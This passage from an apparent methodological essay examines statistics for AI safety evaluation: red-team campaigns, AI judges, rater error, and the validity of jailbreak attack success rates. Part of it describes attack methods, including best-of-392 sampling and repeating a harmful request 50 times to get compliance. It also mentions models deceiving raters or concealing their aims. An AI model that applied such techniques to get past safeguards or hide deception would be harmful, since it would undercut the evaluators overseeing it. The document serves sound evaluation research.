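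Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then cuts the odds of danger ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead succeed 85% of the time against the acceptable model, five failures cut the odds less than eightfold. Measuring the success rate against a dangerous model requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. A whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

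These calculations need independent trials and a clear unit of analysis. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience, is therefore unknown.

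### Certifying that a rate is below a threshold

Certification uses the bound to decide whether to approve a model. The evaluator chooses a threshold failure rate t and approves the model only if the data would be unlikely at a true rate of t or more. She wants at most a 5% chance of approving a model whose true rate is that high.

With human labels alone, she can do this exactly at any sample size by fixing in advance how many failures to allow. For a threshold of 1%, the options include:

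| Failures allowed | Human labels | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Under all three plans, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of being approved. Extra labels make a good model less likely to be rejected because its sample happened to include one failure.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) add an AI judge in *Noisy but Valid*. They estimate its sensitivity and specificity from the labelled sample, then substitute t for θ in the flag-rate formula behind the Rogan–Gladen correction. The result, t′, is the share of outputs the judge would flag if the true rate were exactly t.

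They approve the model if the judge's flag rate on the large set is more than 1.645 standard errors below t′. The squared standard error is the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen variance, again with t in place of θ, so it allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The test assumes that the human labels are correct, that both sets are independent samples from one distribution, and that nobody chose the judge using the labelled sample.

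In the running example, a threshold of 13% gives a t′ of 14.75% and a cutoff of 12.8%. The judge flags 12.5%, so the model narrowly passes. Over repeated samples, this test would pass a model with a true rate of 10% about 60% of the time, compared with 65% for a test on the 500 human labels alone and about 90% for one based on PPI++. This test is Rogan–Gladen in another form, so it gives a mediocre judge too much weight.

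Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with small toxicity classifiers on two datasets of online comments and with Alpaca-7B on the SafeRLHF safety dataset, using Llama models as judges. All the methods kept the rate of wrong approvals near the 5% target. When the judge was accurate, the judge-based test approved more good models than a test using only human labels, but tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better. None matched an ideal test that knew the judge's error rates in advance. Feng and colleagues defend their method mainly as a way to diagnose judges, since it shows which of the judge's error rates limits the test.

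In their abstract, they promise error control in finite samples, but their theorem is weaker. It bounds the chance of a wrong approval by 5% plus a term that shrinks as the square roots of N and of the numbers of labelled failures and non-failures grow. That term can be large when the labelled sample contains few failures, and they acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor when failures are rare.

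In the rare-failure example, the true rate is 0.1%, so 61% of samples of 500 labels contain no failures and can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Even if the evaluator knew the sensitivity was 90%, uncertainty in the specificity would mean that the judge had to flag less than about 0.4% of outputs for the model to pass a 0.2% threshold. The judge flags 1.1%, mostly by mistake, so the model would almost never pass, though its true rate is below the threshold. Feng and colleagues suggest exact bounds for such cases. An exact test on human labels alone can certify the 0.2% threshold after 1,497 labels with no failures, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass only 22% of the time.

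## What the human labels measure

Every method so far assumes that the human labels are true, including an exact test on those labels, which needs neither a judge nor a normal approximation. But raters can make random errors, such as misclicks. They can also all miss the same deception if it is too subtle. They can also disagree because the question has no single right answer, and then the rate depends on whose judgments count.

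### Random slips

On a rating scale, random errors tend to cancel. If raters score honesty from 1 to 5 and are too harsh as often as too lenient, the average stays correct and only the confidence interval widens. If the errors vary as much as the true scores do, the interval is about 41% wider.

Yes-or-no labels are less forgiving, because a slip on an honest answer can only add a false deception and a slip on a deceptive one can only remove a real one. Write h1 and h0 for the raters' own sensitivity and specificity. The share of answers they call deceptive is then

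r = θh1 + (1 − θ)(1 − h0),

as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. This has the same form as the judge's flag rate. Suppose raters press the wrong button on 2% of answers. At a true rate of 10% they call 11.6% of answers deceptive, and every method that trusts their labels estimates 11.6%. In the running example, the 95% interval from PPI++ would contain the true rate only about 71% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, the same raters would report almost 3%.

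The raters' slips cancel only when misses and false alarms are equally common. If 10% of answers are deceptive, this happens when raters miss 9% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones. The estimate is then centred on the true rate, but the judge's labels correlate less with the human labels because the slips add noise. If the slips are unrelated to the judge's errors, the squared correlation ρ² falls from 0.46 to 0.37 and the interval widens from ±0.0195 to ±0.021.

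When failures are rare, even a low rate of rater error can change the result. If raters wrongly flag one honest answer in 1,000, a model that never fails would pass the 1,497-label test for a 0.2% threshold only 22% of the time.

Taking the majority vote of three raters removes most random errors. If each rater is independently wrong on 2% of answers, the majority is wrong on about 0.12%. Using three raters triples the cost of each label.

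### Deceptions that every rater misses

A majority vote doesn't help if the raters all make the same mistake. Suppose the true rate of deception is 10%, but 30% of deceptions are too subtle for any of the raters to catch, so they find a rate of 7%. An evaluator with 500 human labels, whose sample matches that 7% rate exactly, gets an interval from 4.8% to 9.2%. With 5,000 labels she gets 6.3% to 7.7%, which is narrower but still excludes the true rate. She can't detect the error by checking whether the raters disagree, because they agree on every answer.

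Human labels can make the estimate worse when the judge is more accurate than the raters. A perfect judge would flag the 10% of answers that are deceptive, but the rectifier would subtract the three percentage points that the raters missed and return 7%. The evaluator could detect this error by asking an expert to reread the answers that the judge flagged and the raters passed, about 15 of the 500. That check would not find deceptions that both the judge and the raters missed.

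### Correcting for rater error

Choi and colleagues correct the rate measured from human labels with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the raters' error rates in place of the judge's. Suppose 10% of answers are deceptive, and raters catch 70% of those and wrongly flag 1% of honest answers. They then label 7.9% of answers deceptive, and the formula recovers the true rate, (0.079 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01) = 0.10.

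Dividing by 0.69 multiplies the variance by about 2.1, and the evaluator must also estimate the raters' error rates, usually from expert-adjudicated answers. With 500 ordinary labels, and error rates estimated from 50 deceptive and 450 honest adjudicated answers, the interval is ±0.041. Unlimited ordinary labels would only reduce it to ±0.022. If the 500 adjudicated answers were a random sample of the target, the expert labels alone would give ±0.026, and the evaluator could treat the ordinary raters as another judge. The correction is therefore most useful when the adjudicated answers come from a different source, and it then depends on the raters' error rates being the same on those answers as on the target.

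Measuring a judge's error rates against imperfect raters requires the extra assumption that, given the truth about an answer, the judge's errors are independent of the raters'. This is doubtful, since a subtle deception is probably hard for both to catch. Suppose raters catch 70% of deceptions and raise no false alarms, and the running example's judge catches all of those deceptions plus a third of the rest. The correction would put the judge's sensitivity at 1.00 and its specificity at 0.97, when the true values are 0.80 and 0.95. If the evaluator then used the corrected values on a model that deceives 30% of the time, she would estimate that it deceives 25% of the time.

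If nobody knows how reliable the raters are, one label per answer is not enough to determine the true rate. Using three raters per answer can help, because the evaluator then observes how often zero, one, two or three of them say "deceptive". Those four shares add up to one, so they give three equations for the three unknowns θ, h1 and h0. This works only if the raters err independently and have the same error rates. Choi and colleagues' experiments use multiple-choice tests with answer keys, so they don't show how well any of these corrections works on real raters.

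### An unreliable reference

The estimated 77% human accuracy on *TASTE*, the test of judging safety proposals, measures agreement between researchers, not accuracy against a known truth. Each label comes from one researcher, and Baig and colleagues compared it with scores drawn at random from two others who had not discussed the proposal with that researcher. They found 83% agreement when they counted only pairs that a single other researcher had scored in full, but this covered 50 of the 92 pairs.

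Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and researchers err independently and equally often. Then 77% agreement means each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would match the labels on only 87% of pairs, and the best model, which matched them on 60%, would have picked the better proposal on about 64%. The 53% agreement before discussion would mean each researcher was right only 62% of the time.

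The researchers' recorded discussions suggest that this calculation is too simple. A language model sorted their disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
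| Different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

Careful reading and better background knowledge would resolve the first three kinds of disagreement. Disagreements that come from different expectations about facts have a right answer, but nobody knew it yet. No evidence would settle how much weight to give novelty relative to tractability, so asking which researcher was accurate makes little sense for about a fifth of the disagreements.

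*TASTE* keeps only the clearest comparisons, which makes its labels more reliable but narrows the estimand to agreement on clear cases.

### When no single label is right

Low agreement alone does not show whether raters are careless or the question has no single right answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people per task scored work that participants had produced with AI. Agreement was highest on an image task with a target to match and lower on two open-ended tasks, both among the humans and between the humans and an AI judge. The paper attributes this to the subjectivity of the tasks rather than to an unreliable judge. That is plausible, although careless raters would probably also agree less on open-ended work.

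When raters legitimately disagree, the evaluator has to decide how to combine their ratings. Suppose all raters would call the same 6% of answers deceptive, 40% of raters would call another 10% deceptive, and none would call the rest deceptive.

| Rule for calling an answer deceptive | Rate |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen rater says so | 10.0% |
| At least two of three raters say so | 9.5% |
| Most of the rater population would say so | 6.0% |
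| At least one of three raters says so | 13.8% |
| Anyone in the rater population would say so | 16.0% |

None of these rates is truer than the others. Prediction-powered inference can give a valid interval for the rate under any rule that the evaluator can apply to her labelled sample, but with one rating per answer it estimates the rate in the first row. The rate under majority vote also depends on the number of raters, and is 9.5% with three raters and 6% with everyone.

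### Forced choices and the choice of judge

A single rater may also find more than one label reasonable, a condition that Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most labelling tasks force raters to pick one label anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), they write the recorded ratings of each item as a product:

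recorded labels = (how raters choose among labels they accept) × (how often they slip) × (which labels they find reasonable).

The model's first two factors are tables of probabilities, assumed to be the same for every rater. Forced-choice data show only the product of the factors. To learn which labels people find reasonable, an evaluator would need separate information on how they choose among those labels and how often they make mistakes.

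This can lead her to pick the wrong judge. Suppose that of 100 answers, 10 are clearly deceptive, 70 are clearly honest, and 20 could reasonably get either label. When forced to choose, humans call all 20 honest. Judge A correctly identifies which answers are deceptive, honest or ambiguous, but calls the ambiguous ones deceptive when forced to choose. Judge B calls them honest and also misses half of the clear deceptions. Forced-choice agreement is 80% for A and 95% for B, so B looks better. If humans and judges could select every label they found reasonable, A would match the humans on all 100 answers, while B would match them on 75 if it still labelled the ambiguous answers only as honest.

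Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. Judges selected through forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with multi-label ratings. A simple precaution is to let raters select several labels, or to add a "maybe" option for answers that could go either way.

The earlier version also argues that these findings cast doubt on the reliability of prediction-powered inference, because the method treats a single human rating as the correct label. The interval still has its stated coverage for the average forced-choice rating, but the findings undermine using that average to claim how many answers people would reasonably object to. That claim requires a cutoff, such as calling a comment toxic when half of raters would, and the paper describes the cutoff as a policy decision.

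### Separate rates for groups of raters

When raters disagree, another option is to report a rate for each group of raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) presents a method called perspective-driven inference. It starts with some randomly chosen human ratings and trains a small model to predict the judge's squared error from a rater's demographics. It then collects more ratings from groups where the predicted error is high, and corrects for the uneven sampling with inverse-probability weights, as in active sampling.

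The test used 1,000 offensiveness ratings of online comments, with GPT-5.2 as the judge and a budget of 200 human ratings. The target coverage was 90%, and the averages are over three age groups.

| Method | Average coverage | Average error (percentage points) | Error for raters aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12% | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Judge role-playing the rater's group | 13% | 19.7 | 28.4 |
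| Judge with a few human examples | 53% | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| PPI++ with randomly chosen ratings | 95% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Perspective-driven inference | 95% | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the judge separately for each group, which PPI++ with random ratings also does. Role-playing, a common way to imitate a group's views, produced intervals that never contained the true average for raters aged 35 to 49. Adaptive sampling slightly reduced the error for the oldest group but raised it on average. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to help groups that the judge models badly, not as a general replacement for random sampling.

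On politeness ratings, it raised coverage for the oldest group from 85% to 95%. With only 20 trials, that means 19 intervals instead of 17, which could easily be chance. The group received an average of 12 human ratings, up from nine, but both are too few for a precise estimate. An evaluator who knows in advance which groups matter could instead set a quota for each.

Even with a rate for each group of raters, the overall rate depends on how the groups are weighted. If younger raters call 8% of answers deceptive and older raters 16%, the overall rate is 10% for a rater pool that is three-quarters younger and 12% for a user base split evenly between the two groups. Doubly robust weights can move the estimate from 10% to 12%, but someone must first decide that users' judgments are the ones to measure. For a question such as whether medical advice is dangerous, doctors' judgments may matter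 more.

### Attack success rates and safety

If the raters agree and make no mistakes, the interval is statistically valid, but the estimate may still lack construct validity, meaning it does not measure the intended concept. Deception is hard to measure because, as Baig and colleagues point out, detecting it requires attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. Raters who see only an answer may mistake an honest error for a lie or a persuasive lie for an honest answer.

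*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. Developers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each rate as an estimate of a probability, which depends on a definition of success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack. In their view, comparing two rates is meaningful only if the two probabilities are comparable and each reported rate is a valid measurement of its probability.

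One published comparison fails the first part. It reported success rates of 89% for one attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for another. The first attack sampled 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to select the one most likely to count as a success, while the second sampled a single response. An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Even with only 100 requests per attack, the 95% intervals around 89% and 31% would be far apart, but the two rates should not be compared because they measure success over different numbers of tries.

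The success rate over several tries also depends on how failures are spread over requests. A model that always complies with 10% of requests and never with the rest has a success rate of 10% after one try and after 50. A model with a 10% chance of complying with every request also has a rate of 10% after one try, but 99.5% after 50. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in Llama 2. Making sampling more random raised the success rate over 49 tries, while the single-try rate stayed at about 20% except at the most extreme settings.

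They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the study those requests came from, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is uncertain, but a sophisticated attack needs to beat simply repeating the request to count as effective.

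The same 160 requests illustrate invalid measurement. They were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one is for tips on using adult dating apps and another is for an explanation of how adult websites' subscriptions work. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A model that helps with the harmless ones gets a higher attack success rate without being less safe.

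Judge-error shift, where the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on different systems, can also make comparisons invalid. In one of the paper's examples, two systems each comply with half of the requests and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports compliance rates of 46% and 60%. Accurate human labels would correct this, but they would not fix a comparison that uses harmless requests or gives the systems unequal numbers of tries.

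### The case for narrow estimands

A narrow measurement can still be useful if the evaluator states exactly what it covers. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that an attack success rate correctly describes how the judge scored the attacks someone ran. They also exempt red-teaming done only to find examples of failure, without claims about rates. Baig and colleagues defend *TASTE* on similar grounds. Predicting researchers' preferences is only one part of research judgment, but a model that did it well could replace some of the feedback researchers now give each other.

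A developer testing a patch, for instance, could send the same requests to the model before and after applying it, sample one response to each, and have the same raters apply the same rule. If the measured compliance rate falls from 12% to 4%, the patch has very probably reduced compliance with requests of that kind, even if people disagree on how to define safety. The patch could also have made the model refuse harmless requests, which the developer would need to measure separately.

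However, a measurement can be exactly defined and still be irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Raters would almost never disagree, and the evaluator could make the interval as narrow as they liked, but the rate would have nothing to do with safety.

The reply therefore works best when a decision depends on the narrow quantity itself. If a company wants to know how many answers its users would find deceptive, the judgments of a random sample of users are the right reference by definition. But to find out whether its model conceals its aims, the company needs evidence that raters can detect concealment. One way to get this evidence is to test raters on answers from models that researchers have trained to deceive, where the truth is known, though those deceptions may be easier to spot than ones that arise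 by accident.
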